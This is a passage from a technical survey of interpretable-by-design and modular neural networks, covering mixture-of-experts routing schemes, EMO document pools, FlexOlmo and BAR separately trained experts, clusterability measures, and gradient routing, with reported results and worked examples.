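The small MoE-X, trained on web text, had a perplexity (the exponential of the next-token loss, where lower is better) of 19.42 on one collection of web pages, compared with 22.83 for GPT-2. But MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 used 124 million, so a fairer comparison is with a standard MoE model of the same size as MoE-X, which reached 18.36. At the larger size, with 555 million parameters per token, MoE-X did better than the standard MoE model on two of four text collections and worse on the other two. The design therefore appears to make language modelling only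 slightly worse than in an ordinary MoE model.

To test readability in language, Yang and colleagues sampled 1,000 neurons. A language model described each neuron and then used the description to guess which of 200 passages activated it. Korznikov and colleagues used the same kind of test. The small MoE-X roughly matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the larger one did better. Unlike the autoencoder's directions, MoE-X's neurons are part of the computation being explained.

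### Routing by angle

A standard router multiplies a token's vector by one learned vector per expert. The resulting score depends on both direction and length, so an expert can win simply because its vector is long. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, use only the direction:

$$r_i=\tau\,\frac{h\cdot a_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert a_i\rVert}$$

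Here $h$ is the token's vector, $a_i$ is the expert's vector (its anchor), and $\tau$ controls how sharply the router distinguishes between experts. Suppose the token is (3, 4) and two anchors are (0, 2) and (6, 0). A standard router gives them scores of 8 and 18 and chooses (6, 0). The cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so the new router chooses (0, 2), whose direction is closer to the token's. Every score has the same upper limit, so a reader can compare scores across experts.

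Ternovtsii and Bilak then tested whether this makes the experts themselves more specialised. They trained models with each router on Wikipedia text, repeating every run with three random seeds. Each model had 256 experts in each of four layers and 295 million parameters in total. They tried two schedules, one that sent each token to a single expert at first and to four later, and another that started with two experts and moved to four.

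| Schedule | Perplexity, cosine | Perplexity, standard |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, then four | 12.57 | 12.45 |
| Two experts, then four | 12.52 | 12.57 |

Three language models also rated how well each expert's ten most characteristic tokens fitted together, on a scale of 1 to 10. They rated 2,041 of the 2,048 experts in two models, without being told which router each expert came from. The cosine router's experts scored 0.12 to 0.18 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With both routers, the raters classed about half the experts (44 to 54 per cent) as specialising in syntax, such as punctuation, suffixes or function words, and only 18 to 37 per cent as specialising in a topic or other kind of meaning.

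The gain is therefore in inspection, and it is limited. The score measures how close a token is to an anchor, but someone must still work out what the anchor means. In an example sentence about a film, "film" went mainly to an expert whose top tokens included "film" and "movie", but "positive" went mainly to one whose top tokens were "is", "Bell" and "Mah", which do not explain the routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak acknowledge that the computation inside each expert remains opaque.

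### Experts with a single neuron

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, April 2026) combines cosine routing with the smallest possible experts, whose weights have rank 1. Each expert reads one direction in the residual stream, applies an activation function, and writes along one direction. The router maps each token to a vector in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The models have 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers, each with 1,024 experts.

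Because an expert writes in only one direction, one can multiply that direction by the model's output matrix and list the tokens whose scores it raises most. One expert raises "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome", and another "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts:

| Type of expert | Share |
|---|---|
| Clear specialist in one category | 15% |
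| Reads one concept and writes another | 8% |
| Collects very frequent tokens and text-processing debris | 12% |
| Moderately polysemantic | 65% |

Their construction guarantees only that each expert has one input direction and one output direction, although they call the experts "monosemantic by construction". Every neuron in an ordinary MLP also has one of each, and polysemanticity was first found in neurons. A single direction can raise the scores of unrelated words, and by their own count it usually does.

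The labelled experts affect the output. Ternovtsii and Bilak steered the model by moving a token's position towards that of a chosen expert, which made the router more likely to select that expert. In one test, steering towards an expert for words about time raised the total probability of such words from 0.17 to 0.49. Across 44 prompts, the median increase was 321 per cent, and the probability moved in the expected direction for 98 per cent of the prompts. Effects in other categories were often much smaller, such as 19 per cent for legal words and 3 per cent for social ones.

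Moving a token's position also changes its similarity to every other expert in the layer, so the effect doesn't come from one expert alone. Steering towards two experts in the same layer at once reduced the increase for words about time from 567 to 41 per cent.

Blocking a single expert is a cleaner test. Blocking the expert labelled for time words lowered the probability of those words by 34 per cent, and blocking the one for geographic words lowered theirs by 23 per cent. Blocking the experts for numbers or for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert also had no effect, but this is a weak control because the model uses only about 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts on each token, so a random one would usually have been inactive. Comparing the effect of blocking the labelled expert with that of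 blocking another active one would show more clearly whether the label matters.

Steering also works with a standard router, where it raised the probability of geographic words by up to 293 per cent. The standard-router model had a slightly lower perplexity (32.76) than the cosine models (33.93 and 34.62). As in the earlier comparison, the benefit of cosine routing is that the right expert is easier to find.

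### The four designs by the same standard

| Design | Tested labels | Effect of removal on other abilities | Cost against an ordinary model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 32% of experts have a domain label, tested only in bulk | Small on average in other domains | 0.6 to 1.7 points lower on benchmarks, with about 8% more computation | 4.1 billion parameters |
| MoE-X | A sample of 1,000 neurons, with an average score | Not reported | Close to a standard MoE model | 555 million active parameters |
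| Cosine routing | Ratings for nearly all experts, but no test of whether a label predicts behaviour | Not reported | From 0.4% lower to 1% higher perplexity than a standard router | 559 million parameters |
| Single-neuron experts | 15% labelled by hand, about ten categories tested by steering | No change on control prompts after rewriting one expert, and no benchmarks | 4 to 6% higher perplexity than a standard router | 84 million parameters |

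Of the four designs, Monet is by far the largest and has the best evidence on what removing experts does, but its labels are as broad as "history". The single-neuron design has the most specific labels and the smallest models. None of the four has a count of how many individual experts have a label that both predicts when the expert runs and explains what changes without it.

### Whether more or smaller experts help

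Park and colleagues attribute OLMoE's lack of domain experts to its having too few experts. Results from other designs give less reason to expect that adding experts would help. In the chess comparison, a standard MoE model with eight large experts had higher coverage than both Monet and PEER, which have far more experts of smaller size. In the cosine study, doubling the number of experts from 128 to 256 lowered perplexity from 12.75 to 12.57, but the similarity of an expert's top tokens, as measured by a separate language model, stayed at 0.36.

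The training schedule mattered more. Sending each token to one expert at the start of training gave a similarity of 0.36, while starting with two gave 0.33, and this held for both routers. Working alone early in training may force each expert to develop its own function. But doubling the number of experts is a small step compared with going from 64 to 262,144, and no one appears to have varied the number over that range while keeping everything else fixed.

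Small experts can also share meanings. *Interpretable by Construction*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, reports on models that extend PEER and Monet with pools of single-neuron experts. Its author trained models with fewer than a billion parameters, each for under a day, and found pools that specialise in areas such as code or biomedical text. The author says the work has not yet achieved its goal of monosemantic experts.

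A commenter on the post explains how next-token training could defeat the design. If expert 1 alone means "dog", expert 2 alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird", the model has stored three concepts in two experts. Superposition has then moved from the neurons inside an expert to combinations of experts. The author's models allow up to 12 experts per layer on each token, so many such combinations are possible.

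The author proposes checking whether pairs of experts run together more often than their separate frequencies predict. Clean experts could fail this check too, since an expert for hospitals and one for diseases would often run together. A more direct test would compare a pair's effect on the output with the sum of each expert's effect alone. Another LessWrong post, which explains Park and colleagues' *Monet* and shares its title, suggests training a version in which each of the router's heads picks only one expert. That would reduce the number of combinations, but the combination of experts the heads pick could still encode information that no single expert does.

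## Expert groups that work on their own: EMO and separately trained modules

The designs in the previous section aim for single experts or neurons that a person can interpret, but a group of experts could also be useful. If a quarter of a model's experts could answer medical questions without the rest, an analyst would have a module with a known use, even if no single expert in it had a clear meaning. Ordinary MoE models can't be divided this way. They send neighbouring tokens to different experts, so even a short text on one subject uses much of the model.

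*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changes pretraining so that such groups form, without specifying the subjects in advance. It relies on document boundaries, because the tokens in one document usually belong to one subject.

### One pool of experts per document

In EMO, all the tokens in a document have to choose their experts from the same pool, and the router picks the pool. It computes its usual proportions $p_t$ for each token $t$ and averages them over the document's $T$ tokens. The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the pool:

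$$\mathcal{D}=\mathrm{TopK}_d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)$$

The layer then sets the proportions of all other experts to zero, rescales the rest so that they sum to one, and runs the best $k$ for each token. The following invented document has three tokens, and the layer has four experts, a pool of two, and one active expert per token:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
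|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Token 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Token 3 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

A and B form the pool. Token 2 would have gone to C but now goes to B, whose proportion rises to 0.35/0.45, or 0.78. The next document may get a different pool. If $d$ equals $k$, every token in a document uses the same experts, and if $d$ covers all the experts, the model is an ordinary MoE.

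Restricting a document to a pool of experts presumably raises the loss least when those experts have learned from similar documents, so training favors giving similar documents similar pools. The loss doesn't explicitly reward sorting documents by subject.

Load balancing works against this when training programs apply it to small batches, often separately on each chip. Wang and colleagues instead measured the experts' loads across all the chips. This let different documents use different experts and made training more stable.

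Pool size also affects accuracy. In trials with 130 billion tokens, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU when it kept 32 experts, but only 33.6 per cent with all of them. EMO therefore draws the pool size at random for each document, from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose. The remaining expert runs on every token. Random pool sizes raised the scores to 37.0 per cent with 32 experts and 38.1 per cent with all of them.

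### Keeping a quarter or an eighth of the experts

The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active on each token, and 128 experts per layer, of which 8 run. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, followed by 50 billion more at a falling learning rate. They trained a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same data, so the two models differ only in their training objective. With all experts available, they scored as follows:

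| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores about one point lower on average, which Wang and colleagues describe as matching performance. The pattern is the same in a second pair of models, trained on only 130 billion tokens, where EMO is ahead only on MMLU. The constraint therefore probably reduces performance slightly.

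The team found the experts for a subject by running the model on sample questions and ranking the experts in each layer by average routing proportion. They deleted all but the highest-ranked experts and tested the remaining model on other questions about the subject. The last column of the table shows a standard MoE that trained with document pools only during the final 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, GSM8K | Pools added late, MMLU |
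|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 (25%) | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

These scores fit the headline claim that EMO loses about 1 percentage point when it keeps a quarter of its experts and about 3 when it keeps an eighth. Guessing gives 25 per cent on MMLU, so EMO's losses on that benchmark are about 8 and 16 per cent of its advantage over guessing. The standard MoE lost about 10 and 15 points. On MMLU, losses of that size would remove more than half of its advantage with a quarter of the experts and nearly all of it with an eighth.

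Wang and colleagues also tried Easy-EP, a more computationally demanding way to choose experts, but the standard MoE's score still fell sharply as the groups became smaller. EMO did about equally well with both methods, and a single sample question with worked examples was enough to find a good group. Randomly chosen groups soon did no better than guessing. In the experiments with 130 billion tokens, EMO's 32-expert groups matched or beat an MoE model trained from scratch with only 32 experts. Keeping fewer experts saves memory but not much computation, because eight still run on each token.

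The MMLU average leaves out one of 17 categories, a mixture of subjects called "other". On this category, EMO's small groups did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that the groups are specialised. That is plausible, but it also means the good results apply to questions with a clear subject.

Expert groups therefore remain usable after a long end-to-end training run, at least when the constraint applies throughout. When the constraint is added late, the groups work less well, and a model using a quarter of its experts loses 3.5 points on MMLU instead of 1.4. But adding it late takes only about 5 per cent more training, so it is an option for existing MoE models.

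### Groups for subjects instead of prepositions

To see what the groups had in common, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 pretraining documents and sorted them into 32 clusters by their routing proportions. A language model then labeled the clusters. The standard MoE's labels included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included health and wellness, news reporting, US politics, and film and music reviews. *EMO* (2026), a summary by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where part of the team works, gives the example of a health article. Almost all its tokens fall into EMO's health cluster, while the standard model puts more of them in a cluster of possessives and definite articles than in any other.

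Part of this difference follows from the training rule, which makes tokens in the same document share experts. But the rule doesn't make two different documents about health use the same pool, so the similarity between documents is more informative. Wang and colleagues measured it on 20 million web documents that already had labels for 24 subjects. They averaged the routing proportions for each subject and compared the averages by cosine similarity. For most pairs of subjects, the similarity was above 0.6 in the standard MoE but below 0.4 in EMO, especially in the later layers. Early layers showed little separation in either model.

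The clusters differ from the groups in the deletion test, which came from ranking experts on exam questions. Lasy and colleagues tested whether their descriptions of single experts predict the routing of new text, but nobody has done this for the clusters' names.

### Enough for a subject, but not the only place

The deletion test shows that a group is sufficient, meaning it can answer questions on its subject without the other experts. For many safety purposes, the group must also be exclusive, meaning the knowledge is stored nowhere else. Suppose experts A and B both store a fact. A is sufficient, because the model retains the fact when B is deleted. But deleting A is useless as a safeguard, because B still stores the fact.

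Testing for exclusiveness requires removing a group and checking whether performance drops on its subject but not on others. Wang and colleagues propose switching off groups, for instance those for gambling or adult content in products for children, or to restrict access to biomedical knowledge, but they report no test of this kind.

EMO's groups are probably not exclusive. Keeping 32 experts per layer for each of 16 subjects means filling 512 places from only 128 experts, so an average expert belongs to four groups. Removing the group for one subject would therefore damage others. Pool sizes during training were also spread evenly from 8 to 127, so about half of all documents could use more than half of the experts. Medical facts occur in news and fiction too, and the training objective doesn't penalise storing them twice. The attention layers and the always-active expert process every token,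 so they can learn from every subject.

Removal tests on ordinary MoE models show how much the remaining experts can compensate. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports tests that removed the seven most heavily weighted of the eight active experts in one layer of OLMoE at a time. In five of the six layers tested, this raised the loss by less than 0.09 on average. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.43, mostly because of large increases on a minority of tokens. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), researchers switched off the experts that seemed to hold a particular fact. One model then failed in every language on only 69 of 381 questions, so most of the facts remained accessible in at least one language.

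Removing neurons from many experts at once can do more damage. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a test that zeroed the 10 per cent of neurons most important for one domain. Performance on that domain's tasks fell by a large amount, but only by a small amount when the same number of unimportant neurons were removed. The model therefore relied on the important neurons for these tasks, but some of them were shared with other domains, so the test does not show that they serve only one domain.

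Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, removed groups of experts from Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model, to test whether each removal mainly damaged one domain. For each of six domains, they chose the 16 experts whose use increased most on text from that domain. They set two criteria before removing any experts. Removing a group had to damage its domain more than removing 16 random experts did, and it could damage any other domain at most a third as much.

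Only the Arabic experts clearly passed. Removing them raised the loss by 1.80 per token on Arabic text and by at most 0.43 in any other language (English). Removing the Spanish experts raised the loss by 1.29 in Spanish and by 0.43 in Arabic, almost exactly a third as much. The Spanish experts failed once Salomone and colleagues allowed for statistical uncertainty. The experts for Chinese, mathematics, code and general reasoning also failed, though the result for mathematics depended on whether the test measured the loss on solutions or the share of correct answers.

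The method may have missed some modules, because each group appears to consist of the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next, so a real module could consist of differently numbered experts in different layers. Command A+ was also trained without document pools, so its results don't show how EMO would do, but it would be natural to run the same test on EMO.

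Training can directly aim to confine certain knowledge to certain experts. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added new experts to existing MoE models and used gradient masks, among other methods, to move hazardous knowledge into them. In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing these experts lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous biology by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. Some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts and in weights that the procedure had left frozen, so Jin and colleagues added a step to suppress it.

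### FlexOlmo: a separate expert for each dataset

Modules can also learn from different data from the start. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let organisations contribute to one model without sharing their data. It starts with a dense public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each organisation turns this model into an MoE with two experts, both copies of the public MLPs. It freezes one copy and all the attention layers, then trains only the other copy and that copy's row in the router on its own data.

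The frozen copy serves as an anchor. Each new expert learns to work with the same public expert, which makes it easier to combine the experts later, although they have never run together. To merge them, one places the experts side by side in each layer and stacks their router rows into a single matrix. Each new expert has competed only with the public one, not with the other newcomers. The router therefore adds a negative constant $b_i$ to expert $i$'s score, so that it beats the public expert only if

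$$r_i\cdot x+b_i>r_{\text{pub}}\cdot x$$

where $x$ is the token's vector and $r_i$ and $r_{\text{pub}}$ are the two router rows. Without coordinated training, a version of the model averaged 38.8 on eight groups of benchmarks, barely above the public model's 36.9.

For a comparison with joint training, Shi and colleagues used public text, mathematics, educational text and code:

| Model | Average score |
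|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, no training after the merge | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned on public text | 47.8 |
| Joint MoE, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint MoE, same data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

Separate training therefore did slightly better than joint training with the same compute, but about 4 points worse than joint training on all the data. The largest FlexOlmo model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active.

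Memory use is a more serious drawback. Each additional dataset adds an expert as large as the MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter model. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes FlexMoRE, a Danish project that replaces most of these experts with compact approximations. Its best version outperformed a model with full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters.

### Branch-Adapt-Route: separate training after pretraining

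FlexOlmo's method stops working when a model learns new behaviour instead of new knowledge. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tried to add tool use, which involves new tokens for calling a program. The expert scored 20.3 on a tool-use test with the embeddings and output layer frozen, and 46.4 with both trainable. According to Ai2's shorter account, *Train separately, merge together*, reinforcement learning brought no improvement while the shared weights stayed frozen.

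Their method, Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR), therefore unfreezes the shared weights in stages. Each expert starts beside a frozen anchor, as in FlexOlmo. All the shared weights stay frozen during mid-training, when the expert continues pretraining on specialist text. The embeddings and output layer can change during training on example answers. The attention layers can change as well during reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. Each expert ends up with its own version of the shared weights. BAR averages these versions and then trains only the router, on 5 per cent of the example answers.

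Morrison and colleagues added four experts to a 7-billion-parameter model and compared the result with joint retraining:

| Model | Overall | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| BAR, five experts | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Joint retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
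| Joint retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |

The overall score also includes knowledge and reasoning, which hardly changed. Full joint retraining is still the best, mainly because it scores higher in code. BAR lost 10 points in chat, about twice as many as either retrained model. The retrained models are dense and have 7 billion parameters, so BAR uses much more memory and computation per token than they do.

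Updating a model with BAR takes less compute than retraining it jointly. Suppose developers add ten domains one at a time, and training on one domain takes one unit of compute. Joint retraining has to cover every earlier domain again, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, while BAR takes 10, plus a little for the router. Replacing the code expert with a newer one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than 2 points.

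The experts are less independent when the model runs. With four of the five active, the maths score is 55.1, but with three it is 19.5. Yet before the merge, the maths expert and its anchor scored 55.8 on their own. This suggests the router often fails to select the right expert when it can choose only a few.

### What is gained when a module's data are known

Each FlexOlmo expert learns only from the public model and one known dataset, so removing the expert removes everything the model learned from that dataset. This holds for every input and doesn't need to be tested on examples, because it depends only on which data could change which weights. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to the version without router tuning, since the tuning uses public texts that a classifier selected for their resemblance to the private data. EMO has no such guarantee, because any of its experts may have learned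 from any document.

Removing an expert is guaranteed to remove what came from its data, but the model may keep the related ability. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. The model can still write news without that expert, since the public model scored 76.0 on news writing before anyone added a news expert, compared with 80.7 for the full model.

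A dataset's name also doesn't fully describe what its expert does. Training on mathematics raised the score on a broad set of reasoning tasks from 35.6 to 45.4, so removing the maths expert might also remove some general reasoning ability.

BAR loses much of the guarantee. Training each expert changes the shared weights, and the averaged weights keep a trace of each expert's data even if someone deletes the expert. Morrison and colleagues also had to mix general examples into every expert's training, because specialist examples alone badly damaged other abilities. As a result, the maths expert, which had no special safety training, scored 72.7 on safety after learning from examples, compared with 51.3 for the initial model.

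## Modules imposed by penalties and by gradient masks

FlexOlmo's experts are separate because each one learns from a different dataset. Most networks are trained in a single run on mixed data, with no modules defined in advance. There is only weak evidence that these networks form modules on their own for an analyst to find, so researchers also impose modules, either by penalizing connections or by controlling which examples can change which weights.

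### Do modules form on their own?

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, look only at the weights. They treat each neuron as a point and each weight as a link, whose strength is the weight's absolute value. They then divide the neurons into $k$ groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ and score the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

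$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links between group $i$ and the rest of the network. $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of each neuron's links, summed over the neurons in the group. A lower n-cut means that the network divides more cleanly into groups.

Take two neurons, A and B, that feed two others, C and D:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 |

The strengths of each neuron's links add up to 5, so any group of two has a volume of 10. If A goes with C and B with D, the links between the groups have a total strength of 2, and the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. If A goes with D and B with C, those links have a total strength of 8, and the n-cut is 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that leaves the group, which is 20 per cent for the better division and 80 per cent for the worse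 one.

Unequal weights produce some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffle the weights within each layer and cluster the result. If a shuffle assigns both weights of 4 to A, the lowest possible n-cut in the example is about 1.1. A trained network is clusterable in the relative sense if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled versions.

An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports this test for small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The networks were trained normally, then pruned to remove 90 per cent of their weights. Half were also trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero.

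| Images | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | The same with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The differences are consistent but small. The largest is for clothing with dropout, where the average n-cut for four groups was 1.73, compared with 2.01 for the shuffles, meaning that 43 per cent of a group's link strength left the group instead of 50 per cent. The 2020 version describes the trained networks as still rather monolithic. Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffles.

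Filan and colleagues later found that six large, publicly available image classifiers were also more clusterable than about 99 per cent of copies with shuffled weights. They did not test language models.

### What the random images showed

The 2020 study tested whether clusters are a by-product of the training algorithm, regardless of what the network learns, by training networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 of these images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning, none of the 20 was more clustered than all its shuffled versions. The result was less clear when training lasted 50 times as long, because four of 20 networks were more clustered than all their shuffled versions.

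When trained on only 3,000 random images, the networks without dropout could memorise the labels. All ten were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, and about as clusterable as the networks trained on clothing. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning followed by pruning. But random labels have no subjects or subtasks for a module to specialise in, so a low n-cut is not evidence that the groups have separate functions.

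Another experiment gives some support to the idea that separate subtasks help. Filan and colleagues put two images side by side and asked for the last digit of the sum of their classes, so that a network could process each image separately before combining them. Compared with networks for which both images showed the same class, these networks had n-cuts that were further below those of their shuffled versions, but no lower in absolute terms.

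### Penalising a high n-cut

Filan and colleagues also tried to make networks more clusterable. The n-cut depends on a choice of groups, so it is awkward to use as a training loss. They instead used eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the network's links. Its $k$ smallest eigenvalues are all zero if the network consists of $k$ disconnected parts. Small eigenvalues mean that the network is close to splitting in this way, so they added the second, third and fourth smallest to the loss.

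Their networks had three hidden layers of 64 neurons and classified digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Each row averages ten networks, divided into 12 groups:

| Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| With penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
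| With penalty, then pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut without reducing accuracy, but it lowered the n-cut of the shuffles even more. It had evidently affected the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement into groups, perhaps by leaving a few very large weights. With pruning, the arrangement improved too, but accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points, which Filan and colleagues call a small loss. The error rate rose by more than half, from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent.

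A method that requires less computation sets up the groups before training. It gives each neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplies the initial weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, and multiplies all others by 0.6. Training then proceeds as usual. This made simple networks more clusterable without reducing accuracy, but it had much less effect in convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

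### Charging for long connections

Another kind of penalty needs no groups at all. Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed it in 2023 as brain-inspired modular training, on the reasoning that brains save space and energy by keeping most connections short. They used it to make the structure of small networks visible, for example in networks that learn mathematical formulas. Soligo and colleagues adapted it to networks that learn to choose actions through reinforcement learning. They add this cost to the training loss:

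$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}\log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $d_s$ sets how much length matters compared with size, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A weight of 1 has a penalty of 0.69 if $d_{ij}-d_s$ is 1, and 1.39 if it is 3. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is also lower for a few large weights than for many small ones. When $d_{ij}-d_s$ is 1, two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 1.39, while a single weight of 2 has a penalty of 1.10.

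The starting positions are arbitrary, so two neurons that work together may begin far apart. The procedure therefore regularly checks the most strongly connected neurons in each layer and swaps their positions with others if this lowers the total penalty. A swap leaves the network's computation unchanged but reduces the penalty on some useful connections. Soligo and colleagues found clear modules only when they used both the length penalty and the swaps.

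The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They steered an agent through small grids, either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or to fetch the correct one of two keys. As the penalty grew, the networks separated into one module for each axis of movement. Soligo and colleagues tested this by replacing all the weights in one module with −50, which effectively disabled it. In a three-dimensional grid, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In the key task, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. A less strongly penalised network separated less cleanly, and disabling each of its two modules in turn reduced the corresponding moves by 91 and 42 per cent.

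At the point where modules emerged, the success rate fell by 11.4 and 12.5 per cent in the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8 per cent in the key task. Training also took 17 per cent longer. The final networks had 89 to 96.5 per cent fewer parameters, so they need less computation to run.

The penalty doesn't guarantee several modules. In the key task, both modules always shared the input that identifies the right key, because each of them needs it. A network that learned the video game Pong formed a single sparse module. Inspecting the module was still useful because it revealed a strong connection to the opponent's position. The computer opponent follows the ball, so the network had learned a shortcut that would fail against a different opponent. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and trained a more robust player, with only a slight drop in performance.

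### Letting chosen data change only a chosen region

With a penalty, training determines what each module does. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead choose this in advance. They reserve a region of the network for some kind of data, such as text on virology, and block updates from that data elsewhere. The whole network still runs on every example, and only the gradients change. The training program multiplies them by a mask that is usually 1 where the example may update the network and 0 where it may not.

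Consider a network with two weights, $u$ in the general region and $v$ in the reserved one, whose output is $(u+v)x$. A virology example has $x$ = 2, and the right output is 2. With $u$ = 0.3 and $v$ = 0.1 the output is 0.8, which is 1.2 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is −1.2 × 2 = −2.4 for both weights, and a learning rate of 0.1 would raise each of them by 0.24. The mask cancels the change to $u$:

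| | $u$ | $v$ | Output | Output with $v$ deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary update | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 1.08 |
| Masked update | 0.30 | 0.34 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

After the masked update, the network is better at virology, but deleting $v$ leaves it exactly as it would have been without the example.

The reason to use a mask, rather than leave labelled virology text out of training, is that developers will fail to label some examples. Suppose that more labelled examples have raised $v$ to 0.7. The output is now 2, so an unlabelled virology example produces no error and leaves $u$ unchanged. If the developers had instead deleted the labelled examples and trained without $v$, the output would be 0.6, and the unlabelled example would push $u$ up by 0.28. Cloud and colleagues call this effect of the mask absorption. It requires both regions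 to run together. In an older design that they tested for comparison, unlabelled text ran only through the general expert, and deleting the other expert then removed nothing useful.

### First tests of gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress each image of a digit into 32 numbers, with 16 reserved for images of 0 to 4 and 16 for images of 5 to 9. A separate decoder that saw only the second 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur every time. This separation also required a penalty on the size of the 32 numbers.

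One experiment used gradient masks in a language model with 303 million parameters so that training on the word "California" updated only one residual channel in 13 of the 20 layers. The channel also became associated with related words, though the masks had routed only "California" to it. The tokens most closely aligned with the channel in the output matrix included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

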